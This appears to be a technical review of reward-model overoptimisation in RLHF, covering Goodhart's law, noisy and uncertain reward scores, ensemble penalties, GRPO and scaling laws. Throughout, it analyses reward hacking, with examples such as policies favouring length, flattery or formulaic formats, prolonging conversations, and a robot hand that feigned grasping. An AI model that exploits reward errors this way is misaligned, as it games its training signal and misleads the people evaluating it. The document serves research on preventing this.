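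In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high measurement also selects for noise, as in the optimiser's curse. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves into a region where the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, an intervention changes that relationship. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different goals changes it.

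### How much of the gain is real

When replies differ in quality, part of a high score reflects quality and part reflects error. Suppose both are normal and independent, with variances $\tau^2$ for true quality and $\sigma^2$ for error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that a reply whose score is $s$ points above average has an expected true quality only

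$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,s$$

above average. If the two variances are equal, half the apparent gain is real. With both equal to 1, the best-scoring of 16 replies scores 2.50 above average but is truly only 1.25 better. (*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) uses the same formula for AI systems that repeatedly adopt the best-measured change to themselves, and compares it to the equation breeders use to predict how much of a selected trait offspring will inherit.)

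Manheim and Garrabrant say that this kind of Goodhart effect cannot be avoided, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest to beat, by using Bayes' rule. Both claims are right because they concern different losses. Halving the winner's score in the example gives a forecast of 1.25, which is correct on average. But someone who could observe true quality would have picked a reply 1.77 better than average, and no adjustment to the forecast recovers the missing 0.52. The correction also requires knowing how much true quality varies. Ben-Haim asks where those probabilities would come from, which is hard to answer for human satisfaction.

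Training with a KL penalty behaves in the same way. If the quality and error of the reference policy's replies are normally distributed, each with variance 1, the ideal policy's average score rises by $2/\beta$ and its true reward by $1/\beta$. The KL penalty is also $1/\beta$, so although people like the policy's replies more, its true reward minus the penalty is no higher than the starting policy's. Halving the scores before training halves the true gain but cuts the penalty to a quarter, which leaves a net improvement of $0.25/\beta$, compared with $0.5/\beta$ for a perfect reward model. Halving every score has the same effect on the policy as doubling $\beta$, so a developer who knows that the reward model is noisy has a reason to use a stronger penalty.

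### A bonus for uncertain replies

Reward models are usually more accurate for some replies than for others, because people have rated some kinds of reply far more often. Suppose that over refits the score of reply $y$ is normal with mean $r^*(y)$ and variance $\sigma^2(y)$. Its weight before rescaling is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(\hat r(y)/\beta)$, and the average of that weight is

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{r^*(y)+\sigma^2(y)/(2\beta)}{\beta}\right).$$

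Averaged over refits, the reply gets the weight it would have if its true reward were $\sigma^2(y)/(2\beta)$ higher. This happens because the weight grows exponentially with the reward, so an overestimate adds more weight than an equal underestimate removes. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives the same bonus by averaging over possible rewards for a reply instead of over refits.

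A reply with 100 ratings and a standard deviation of 0.14 gets a bonus of 0.01 at $\beta=1$ and 0.10 at $\beta=0.1$. A reply with four ratings and a standard deviation of 0.70 gets a bonus of 0.245 at $\beta=1$ and 2.45 at $\beta=0.1$, which is more than half the width of a five-point scale.

These figures describe weights before rescaling, and probabilities can behave differently. If there are only two replies, equally good, and the reward estimate is certain for one and uncertain for the other, each still gets an average probability of 0.5, because the reward model underrates the uncertain reply as often as it overrates it. The bonus matters when there are many uncertain replies, because any one fit will overrate some of them and the policy will move towards those.

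Suppose the reference policy spreads half its probability over a very large number of accurately scored replies and half over equally many inaccurately scored ones, with independent errors whose standard deviations are 0.14 and 0.70. If all the replies are equally good, the trained policy gives the inaccurately scored group 56% of the probability at $\beta=1$, 72% at $\beta=0.5$ and 98% at $\beta=0.25$. This does no harm by itself. But if the inaccurately scored replies are truly 0.5 points worse, they still get 85% at $\beta=0.25$, whereas a policy trained on the true reward would give them 12%. Average satisfaction then falls by about 0.18 points during training, even though every score is unbiased.

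### When the true reward falls

In that example satisfaction falls because the less accurate scores belong to worse replies. If the errors are normally distributed, equally large for all replies and independent of quality, they reduce the gain from training but don't reverse it. Gao and colleagues point out that a higher score would then always mean a higher expected true reward. In their experiments the true reward eventually fell as the score rose, so at least one of these assumptions must be wrong. They mainly blame extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

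*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme case of this without noise. The true outcome is highest at an intermediate setting of a treatment and zero at the maximum setting. A fitted model that passes the usual accuracy tests predicts the best outcome at the maximum setting. The predicted outcome there is about as good as the true best, so none of the predicted benefit is real. Checking the model on separate data from the same source doesn't help, because few of those data come from that setting.

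Very large errors are another possible cause. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, compare light-tailed errors, such as normally distributed ones, with heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are much more common. They prove that if error and true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can give a few wildly overrated replies slightly more often. This barely changes its KL divergence but can raise its average score without limit, while the true reward stays about the same. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that when errors have much heavier tails than the goal, higher scores go with lower true value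 among the highest-scoring replies.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave 16,000 chatbot texts scores that were close to normally distributed. An automated search found some overrated text, but it was so improbable under the chatbot's policy that producing it 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. This is decent evidence against extreme errors in those models, but it doesn't support the independence assumption, which Kwa and colleagues think fails in practice. A reward model that overrates length or flattery can also do damage without heavy tails.

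### Errors over many steps

In a task with many steps, reward errors also accumulate. The value of an action, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the expected return from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then following policy $\pi$. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, a method for training robots on noisy comparisons, bound the error in this value. Let $\delta$ be an upper bound on the mean absolute error of the reward model, and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Then

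$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho^\pi}\big|\hat Q^\pi(s,a)-Q^\pi_*(s,a)\big|\le\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

The error in the current reward adds at most $\delta$ to the value error on average, the next adds at most $\gamma\delta$, the one after that $\gamma^2\delta$, and so on, for a total of at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Cheng and colleagues used, a mean reward error of 0.05 can become a value error of 5. With 0.5, the highest value the Alexa team tried in its simulator, the same reward error can become a value error of at most 0.1.

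The averages on both sides are over $\rho^\pi$, the situations that policy $\pi$ encounters and the actions it takes. The proof also assumes that this distribution does not change from step to step. A low error on the clips or conversations that people rated therefore guarantees nothing about a policy that behaves differently, and a $\delta$ measured before training may be far too small afterwards.

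With a KL penalty at every step, value errors affect the choice of action the way reward errors affect a single reply. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* and *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) both bound the resulting loss by the square of the value error. If a discount factor of 0.9 makes a reward error ten times larger, the loss at a step can be a hundred times larger, as long as the value errors are small compared with $\beta$.

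Errors often accumulate less than the bound allows. If the errors at successive steps are independent and average zero, they partly cancel, and with $\gamma=0.99$ their discounted sum has a standard deviation only about 7 times that of a single error, instead of 100 times. The total error reaches the bound when the reward model is too high by the same amount at every step. This constant error is harmless in a task that never ends, because it raises the value of every action equally, but it does harm in a conversation, because the policy can affect how long the conversation lasts. A reward model that overrates every turn by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the undiscounted return for each extra turn, so the policy learns to keep people talking longer than they would like.

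## Disagreement between reward models trained alike, and penalties for it

A developer with one fitted reward model cannot tell which of its scores would change in a refit. Fitting several models and comparing their scores gives some idea. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) compared ten reward models with the same design and settings, trained on the same roughly 50,000 comparisons. Their scores for one correct answer to the question of who created Superman differed widely. On four sets of benchmark prompts, the median variance of the ten scores for a single reply was above 3.8, a standard deviation of about 2 points. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 2-point gap between two replies means people prefer the higher-scoring one 88% of the time.

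Some of this disagreement is harmless. Comparisons leave the constant $c(x)$ for each prompt undetermined, so two models can differ by 2 points on every reply to a prompt and still train the same policy. But Banerjee and colleagues found that the gap between the preferred and the rejected reply also varied from model to model, which differences in $c(x)$ cannot explain. So some of the disagreement would affect a policy, though probably less than a variance of 3.8 suggests.

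The ten models are also more alike than their scores suggest. According to an appendix, the team first trained one reward model, based on the language model Gemma-2B. They then froze everything except its output layer, added nine more output layers, and trained all ten for half a pass through the data. Each output layer has 2,048 weights, so the ten models differ in only 20,480 numbers out of more than two billion. Fitting one such layer is a convex problem, so with enough training all ten would have predicted practically the same score gaps between replies. They disagreed because they started from different weights and training stopped early. The experiment did not test how much the scores would change with new ratings.

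### A stronger penalty where the models disagree

Banerjee and colleagues illustrate the danger of uncertain reward estimates with three options, the worst of which has by far the noisiest estimate. The starting policy chooses each option with equal probability and earns an average reward of 1.48. They drew the three estimates 1,000 times and trained a policy on each draw. The usual method produced a policy worse than the starting one in 39% of draws, compared with about 50% if the estimates were pure noise. A method that accounted for each estimate's variance did worse than the starting policy in only 0.15% of draws. But it used the exact variances, which a developer would have to estimate.

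Their method multiplies the KL penalty for each reply by the variance $\sigma^2(x,y)$ of its score:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\hat r(x,y)-\beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

During training, the penalty lowers a reply's reward if the reply has become more probable than it was under the reference policy, and raises it if the reply has become less probable. Both effects are strongest for replies that the ten models disagree about.

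Banerjee and colleagues give the solution as the reference policy with each probability multiplied by $\exp(\hat r/(\beta\sigma^2))$ and rescaled. They compare the exponent to the Sharpe ratio, which measures an investment's return relative to its risk. The formula cannot be quite right, because adding 10 to every score would shift the policy towards the replies with the smallest variances, even though it leaves preferences between replies unchanged. The derivation divides by each reply's own $\sigma^2$, which changes the problem when $\sigma^2$ differs between replies. In the exact solution, scores are measured relative to a threshold that rises by the same constant, so adding it has no effect.

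They also prove that a closely related method, which limits a squared distance from the starting policy instead of the KL divergence, is never more likely than its usual counterpart to end up worse than the starting policy. Their proof omits the condition that probabilities sum to one, but the conclusion still holds with that condition as long as no probability reaches zero. The theorem assumes that errors are normal, independent and unbiased, with known variances. It also requires the cautious policy's region to be no larger than the usual one's, so the cautious policy may gain less on average.

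### Eighty training runs per method

To test the method on language models, Banerjee and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 80 times with ordinary PPO and 80 times with the variance-weighted penalty. They used a larger reward model in place of the true reward.

| GPT-2 | Ordinary PPO | Variance-weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean true reward | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Variance of true reward between runs | 0.076 | 0.012 |
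| Runs that ended below the starting policy | 29% | 5% |

The difference in means could be due to chance, but the differences in variance and risk are far too large for that. The appendices show that in every run the reward for a reply was the average of the same ten scores. The team never refitted the reward model between runs, so reward-model variance contributed nothing to the 0.076. The 0.076 came from the randomness of PPO itself, such as which replies the policy happened to sample, and from chance in the final evaluation. The theorem is about the part of policy variance that comes from differences between reward models, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how reward-model variance harms policies.

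Fewer bad runs are useful whatever the cause, but it isn't clear why the method helped. The KL weight was 0.2 for ordinary PPO and 0.05 times the variance of the ten reward models' scores for the new method. The new penalty therefore equals the ordinary one at a variance of 4 and is 3.5 times as strong at a variance of 14. The team chose these weights to keep both sets of policies about equally far from the reference policy. Perhaps the ten models disagree most about strange replies, and those replies cause some runs to go wrong. Shuffling the variances among the replies and training again would test this explanation, but the paper doesn't report that control.

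In six other settings, the noise came from random sampling instead of fitted reward models. The researchers asked a language model, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, for the range within which a diverse population would rate a text's aesthetic value from 1 to 100. The reward was a random number from that range, and the true reward was the midpoint. The reward was therefore unbiased by construction, and every rollout got fresh noise, which averages out over many rollouts.

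The variance-weighted penalty again reduced the variance between runs, by factors of 2.5 to 9. But the two methods' mean true rewards differed by at most 0.04 points out of 100, and the differences in risk were less consistent. In three of the six settings, the share of runs below the start fell only from 48% to 41% or from 29% to 24%. Banerjee and colleagues report p-values of 0.03 to 0.04 for these three. With 80 runs per method, the test they name gives about 0.19 and 0.24, so chance could easily explain the differences. (The learning rate they list for the smaller of the two language models, about three billionths, would leave it almost unchanged and may be a misprint.)

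An earlier version of the work did vary the reward model. *Towards Reliable Alignment* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) trained GPT-2 to continue the openings of film reviews, and used each of the ten output layers as the reward model for four runs. The variance of the true reward was 0.06 with ordinary PPO and 0.012 with the cautious method. But the mean rose from 0.19 to 0.34 with ordinary PPO and only to 0.22 with the cautious method, a fifth of the gain. If the results were roughly normally distributed, about 39% of the cautious runs would have ended below the starting mean, compared with 27% of the ordinary ones, even though the cautious runs varied less.

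With four runs for each of ten reward models, one could compare runs that shared a reward model with runs that did not, and so separate the policy variance due to the reward model from the variance due to PPO's own randomness. Banerjee and Gopalan report only the total variance, 0.06, which is no larger than the 0.076 that the later experiment found with the reward model held fixed. The comparison is rough because the prompts and reply lengths differed, but it suggests that PPO's randomness caused much of the variance in both experiments.

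### Averages, minimums and variance penalties

Developers can also use disagreement to change the score itself. A group of separately fitted reward models is called an ensemble, and Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of turning an ensemble's scores $\hat r_1,\dots,\hat r_K$ for one reply into a single reward:

- the average, $\bar r$;
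- the minimum, $\min_i \hat r_i$;
- the average minus a multiple of the variance, $\bar r-\lambda s^2$.

If one of five models overrates a reply by 10 points, the average rises by 2 points and the policy can still exploit the error. The minimum rises only if all five models overrate the reply. But using the minimum also lowers the scores of good replies. If the five models' errors are independent and normal, the minimum lies about 1.16 standard deviations below the average, and it falls further as the ensemble grows.

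Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters, in place of human raters, to choose the better reply in each pair. They fitted five much smaller reward models to about 46,000 of its choices. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the choices to imitate disagreement among human raters. They first tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ replies from a fixed policy and returns the one with the highest reward. With $n$ up to 12,500, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single model, and by up to about 75% when some choices were reversed. With reversed choices, the average rule still led to overoptimisation, but the other two rules did not.

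With PPO and no KL penalty, using the minimum reward across the ensemble or penalising variance in its rewards reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to do the same, which restricted the policy so much that performance suffered.

All five models learned from the same choices, including the same reversed ones. They differed only in the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. Coste and colleagues could have given each model a different part of the data, but models trained on less data had been less accurate.

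### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much it matters where the differences between reward models come from. They trained five language models from scratch, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of web text. They fine-tuned each one into five reward models, again with different seeds. They did this for three model sizes and three tasks, including summaries and helpful dialogue, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

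The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point, but two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed about the best of 16 replies more than half the time. Models with other pretraining seeds also gave a model's picks much lower scores than models with the same pretraining seed did, which suggests that the disagreements were not just between replies of about equal quality. This gap remained in the larger models. Models that shared a pretraining seed therefore overrated many of the same replies. The models' rankings also diverged further as a policy trained on one of them, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

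Ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining seeds produced better policies than ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds, and both did better than single models. Using the lowest reward in the ensemble, which had worked well for Coste and colleagues, gave worse results here than using the average, the median or the average minus one standard deviation.

Even the best ensembles failed where all their members made the same mistake. Policies trained to write factual summaries made them too short, and those trained for summary quality made them too long. Dialogue policies overused formulaic answer formats. In one example, every model in the ensemble gave a good score to a long reply that did not answer the question.

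To see why disagreement misses such errors, write model $i$'s score as

$$\hat r_i(y)=r^*(y)+b(y)+e_i(y),$$

where $b$ is the error that all members share and $e_i$ is the member's own. The difference between two members' scores is $e_i-e_j$, so $b$ cancels. Suppose true satisfaction with a reply is 4.0. Five models that all reward length give it 4.6, 4.5, 4.7, 4.6 and 4.6, while five more flexible models give it 3.4, 4.5, 4.1, 3.6 and 4.4. With $\lambda=0.5$, the variance penalty takes 0.002 points off the first average and 0.094 off the second. The first group's reward is then 4.598 and the second group's is 3.906, so the penalty is smallest where the error is largest.

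Low disagreement doesn't even guarantee low reward-model variance, because some of the shared error comes from chance in the ratings.

| Ensemble | What differs between members | What all members share |
|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues | Starting weights of the output layer | The rest of the network and the comparisons |
| Coste and colleagues | Starting weights of the output layer, order of the examples | The pretrained model and the comparisons |
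| Eisenstein and colleagues, fine-tuning seeds | Fine-tuning seed | The pretrained model and the comparisons |
| Eisenstein and colleagues, pretraining seeds | Starting weights and web text in pretraining | The comparisons |

None of these ensembles measures the variation that would come from collecting new ratings. In the example of the refund reply and the apology, models fitted to the same 200 ratings with different seeds would show the standard deviation of 0.15 that comes from the seed, but not the 0.198 that comes from the ratings.

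Disagreement can also be misleadingly high because of the constants $c(x)$. If one of five models scores every reply to a prompt 3 points lower than the others, its score will usually be the minimum, and the other four will have no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small penalty to the loss for any pair of replies whose scores do not sum to zero.

### One formula for the three rules

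Hahami and colleagues, who showed that uncertainty can act as a bonus for a reply, also derive a penalty from which all three of Coste and colleagues' rules follow. Instead of one score, suppose a reply has a distribution $p$ of possible rewards. An imaginary opponent may replace $p$ with a worse distribution $Q$, but pays $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two. The cautious reward is the lowest total the opponent can reach:

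$$\tilde r=\min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}.$$

Let $M=\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ and let $Q^*(r)=p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/M$. Substituting $\log(Q/p)=\log(Q/Q^*)-r/\beta-\log M$ makes the two terms in $\mathbb{E}_Q[r]$ cancel, and leaves $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*)-\beta\log M$. The opponent does best with $Q=Q^*$, so

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

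If the possible rewards are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then $\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]=\exp\!\big(-\mu/\beta+\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)\big)$, and the formula becomes

$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

This is the variance penalty with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$. For an ensemble, $p$ gives each member's score equal probability. When $\beta$ is very large, the penalty for changing the distribution keeps the opponent close to $p$, so $\tilde r$ approaches the average score. As $\beta$ falls towards zero, the opponent can put all the probability on the lowest score, so $\tilde r$ approaches the minimum.

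Suppose ten models score two replies. All ten give the refund reply 4.0. Eight give a more elaborate reply 4.5, but two give it 2.5, so its average is 4.1 and its variance is 0.64. The average rule ranks the elaborate reply higher, while the minimum rule ranks the refund reply higher. The table shows the cautious reward for the elaborate reply. The cautious reward for the refund reply is always 4.0.

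| $\beta$ | Exact formula | Normal approximation, $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.07 | 4.07 |
| 1 | 3.68 | 3.78 |
| 0.2 | 2.82 | 2.50 |
| 0.1 | 2.66 | 0.90 |
| 0.02 | 2.53 | −11.90 |

With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference policy that gives each reply half the time, training on the average would lead the chatbot to give the elaborate reply 73% of the time, while training with the exact formula would lead it to almost never give that reply. Avoiding the elaborate reply prevents a bad mistake if the two dissenting models are right, but if the other eight are right, people lose a reply they would have liked better by half a point.

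At small $\beta$ the normal approximation falls far below the lowest of the ten scores. Hahami and colleagues point out that nothing in the ensemble can justify such a low value, but they still recommend the approximation as the default for small ensembles because a few scores cannot reveal the shape of the distribution. A few scores also give a poor estimate of the variance, which is typically off by 71% with five models. If the scores of a reply have a true standard deviation of 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0.02, the correct penalty is 1 point, but its estimate has a standard deviation of 0.71 points, several times the error the penalty should protect against. Some replies would then win because their five scores happened to fall close together.

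For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues give the opponent the same $\beta$ as the policy, which can produce very large penalties. At $\beta = 0.01$, the weight Coste and colleagues used with PPO, the formula multiplies the variance by 50, whereas a multiplier of 0.5 had worked best in their best-of-$n$ experiments.

Averaging several models' scores is another reason to expect a smaller multiplier. An uncertain but unbiased score brings a bonus of $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the score that the policy trains on. The average of five models with independent errors has a fifth of one model's variance, so a fifth of the penalty would cancel the bonus. Subtracting more could still make sense as protection against shared errors, but the developer can't tell from the disagreement how much more to subtract. Hahami and colleagues trained no policies, so their formula explains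 how the rules are related but doesn't show which works best.

### Unreliable scores in GRPO

GRPO computes each reply's advantage from the scores of its group, so one unreliable score affects the advantages of all the replies. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four replies to a request for a brief, practical tip. A long reply full of bold type and buzzwords scores 20, and a short, useful one scores 8. The group's mean score is 9, so the long reply gets an advantage of +1.66. The useful reply gets −0.15, so the update makes it less probable.

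Scores of 5.5 and 2.5 for the other two replies would fit these figures. With those scores, the useful reply's advantage would have been about +1.5 if the long reply had scored 4 instead of 20.

Pan and colleagues describe this as GRPO amplifying the least reliable score. But dividing by the group's standard deviation limits the effect of a single extreme score. No advantage in a group of four can exceed $\sqrt3$, or about 1.73, so a score of 2,000 would have had hardly more effect than a score of 20. GRPO enlarges errors when the scores in a group are close together, because dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies small differences.

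Their remedy starts with a reward model that predicts quantiles of the rating a reply would receive. The median serves as the score. The model also gives an interval, which the researchers adjust on held-out ratings until it contains about 90% of them, and they convert its width into a noise variance $\sigma_i^2$ for each reply. Subtracting the average noise variance from the variance of the group's scores leaves an estimate of the real variance, $\sigma_s^2$. The new advantage is

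$$\tilde A_i=\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_i^2}\cdot\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\sigma_s}.$$

The interval describes how much ratings vary among similar replies, which is different from disagreement between refits. A reply that divides people would have a wide interval even if the developer had unlimited ratings.

When all the replies in a group are equally noisy, the formula multiplies GRPO's usual advantages by $\sigma_s$ divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If noise accounts for half the variance, the advantages shrink by 29%, and if it accounts for nearly all of it, they shrink almost to zero. The formula therefore works well for groups whose scores differ mainly because of error.

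It works less well on Pan and colleagues' own example. Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the long reply and 1 for each of the others. The long reply's advantage falls from +1.66 to +0.40, but the useful reply's goes from −0.15 to −0.22. The long reply is still the only one that the update favours, because its score of 20 still has full weight in the group's mean. Weighting the mean by the same reliability factors would lower it from 9 to 6.1 and put the useful reply above it. (The published conversion also uses the full width of the interval where the half-width belongs, so for normal errors it makes the noise variance four times too large.)

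Pan and colleagues state in their abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, a policy's exploitation of errors in the reward model, but they train no policies in their experiments. They test how well each method's predictions match ratings in the half of the test data where that method is most certain. The table gives $R^2$ for that half, which is the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain.

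| Dataset | Random half, no uncertainty estimate | Ensemble | Best competing method | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.395 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.632 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.881 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

The improvement over a random half is substantial, so the intervals help identify reliable scores among replies like those in the test data. The lead over the best competitor is modest. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals may become unreliable when a policy starts to produce replies unlike those that people rated.

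### How good the uncertainty estimates are

Every one of these penalties depends on the quality of its uncertainty estimates. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of producing them:

- an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of one frozen language model;
- an ensemble of eight sets of low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions throughout a language model;
- a DPO-trained model that switches off random parts of its final layer and repeats the calculation 20 times;
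- a single linear output layer with a Bayesian estimate of the uncertainty in its weights.

The study trained these on three sets of comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a standard benchmark of paired replies. The study's main score rewards confidence when a method picks the preferred reply and penalises confidence when it picks the other one.

The linear layer did best in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks did better when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The size of the language model and its earlier training mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when that model had already served as a reward model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the study attributes to their greater overconfidence.

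The predicted probabilities were reasonably accurate, with the average gap between the predicted chance that people prefer a reply and how often they did mostly below 0.10. Each method also gave upper and lower bounds for that chance, and the actual frequencies fell outside them by less than 0.04 on average in most settings. One exception was the ensemble of small networks on a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters, where this error rose sharply. The test of the bounds is lenient, since bounds of 0 and 1 would always give zero error.

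Checking calibration against people's choices can reveal errors that the reward models share and their disagreement therefore misses, but only on the replies in the benchmark. *RewardUQ* left out policy training to study the uncertainty estimates on their own. During training, a policy moves towards replies that score well after the penalty, including replies whose uncertainty the estimate understates. An estimate with a small average error on a fixed set of replies can still have large errors on the replies the policy moves towards.

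## How true reward changes as optimisation and rating data grow

To decide how far to train a policy on a reward model and how many ratings to collect, a developer needs to know how each affects the true reward. Neighbouring stages of training produce such similar policies that people would have to rate a great many samples to tell them apart. Most experiments therefore use a second reward model in place of people.

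### Measuring error with a gold reward model

The stand-in is a gold reward model, usually a large model fitted to human ratings. Researchers use it to pick the better reply in each pair, fit a smaller reward model (the proxy) to those choices, and train a policy on the proxy. They score the policy's replies with both models. Gold scores are easy to compute, so researchers can track them throughout training and see where the gold score stops rising with the proxy score.

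The design leaves out the error between the gold model and people. If people overrate apologies, a gold model fitted to their ratings will too, and a policy that apologises constantly will count as a success in the experiment. Gao and colleagues, who used this design in 2022, call this its main limitation. They mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

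The choice of gold model can also matter a good deal. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories. Their 32-billion-parameter gold model was trained on Reddit votes and matched them on 79% of held-out pairs of stories. It rated policies trained on one type of proxy above those trained on another by 135 Elo points in one setting and 269 in a second. On the usual Elo scale, the higher-rated policies should then win about 69% and 82% of comparisons. A different judge model picked their stories in 17 of 40 comparisons in the first setting and 25 of 40 in the second, which is consistent with chance overall. In the first setting, 94% of the stories from the higher-rated policy opened with the same line.

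Researchers don't need a gold model to measure true reward when a program can check answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) used best-of-$n$ sampling on school mathematics problems, and with ordinary methods the share of correct answers rose and then fell as $n$ grew. The rise and fall therefore can't be explained by the use of gold models alone.

### The curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. They trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised against each proxy using best-of-$n$ sampling and PPO without a KL penalty. They measured the amount of optimisation by $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, using the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-$n$, they took the KL divergence to be $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is 5.9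 for $n=1{,}000$.

With the gold score set to zero at the start, two formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\beta$ is a fitted constant, not the weight of the KL penalty. The $\alpha$ term describes the initial gain, and the $\beta$ term describes how fast further optimisation reduces it. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ with a gain of $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$, so halving $\beta$ doubles both. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, but it can't be right at the very start of training, where its slope is infinite.

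Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000, a fairly demanding test. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the true reward peaked later and higher. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, because it started better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the true reward as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. PPO also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same gain, so an amount of divergence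 that is safe for one method may be wrong for the other.

The effect of data was harder to quantify. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score much higher, but making four passes through the same comparisons instead of one did not improve it. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ followed no clean formula as the data grew, so the experiments did not show how much improvement a developer should expect from more ratings.

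### A limit from ratings and a limit from optimisation

Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed an answer. They found that the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget, the largest divergence from the reference policy that the developer allows.

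They derive this from a simple model. There is a large stock of possible replies, and their true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each reply is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$, so $p$ measures how much the ratings collected for one prompt help with another. Someone chooses $M$ pairs for comparison without knowing the rewards or the prompts to come. The reference policy picks among relevant replies without knowing their rewards, so it earns $\mu$ on average. Let $\Delta$ be the average gain over $\mu$ of a policy that uses the comparisons. Then

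$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof bounds the gain in two separate ways. The first uses only the KL budget. For any quantity $f$, the average of $f$ under one distribution is at most the KL divergence from a second distribution plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the second. Take $f=t(R-\mu)$, where $R$ is the true reward of the chosen reply and $t$ is any positive number. Under the reference policy $R$ is normal, so that logarithm is $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives

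$$\Delta\le\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2},$$

and the best choice, $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, gives $\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

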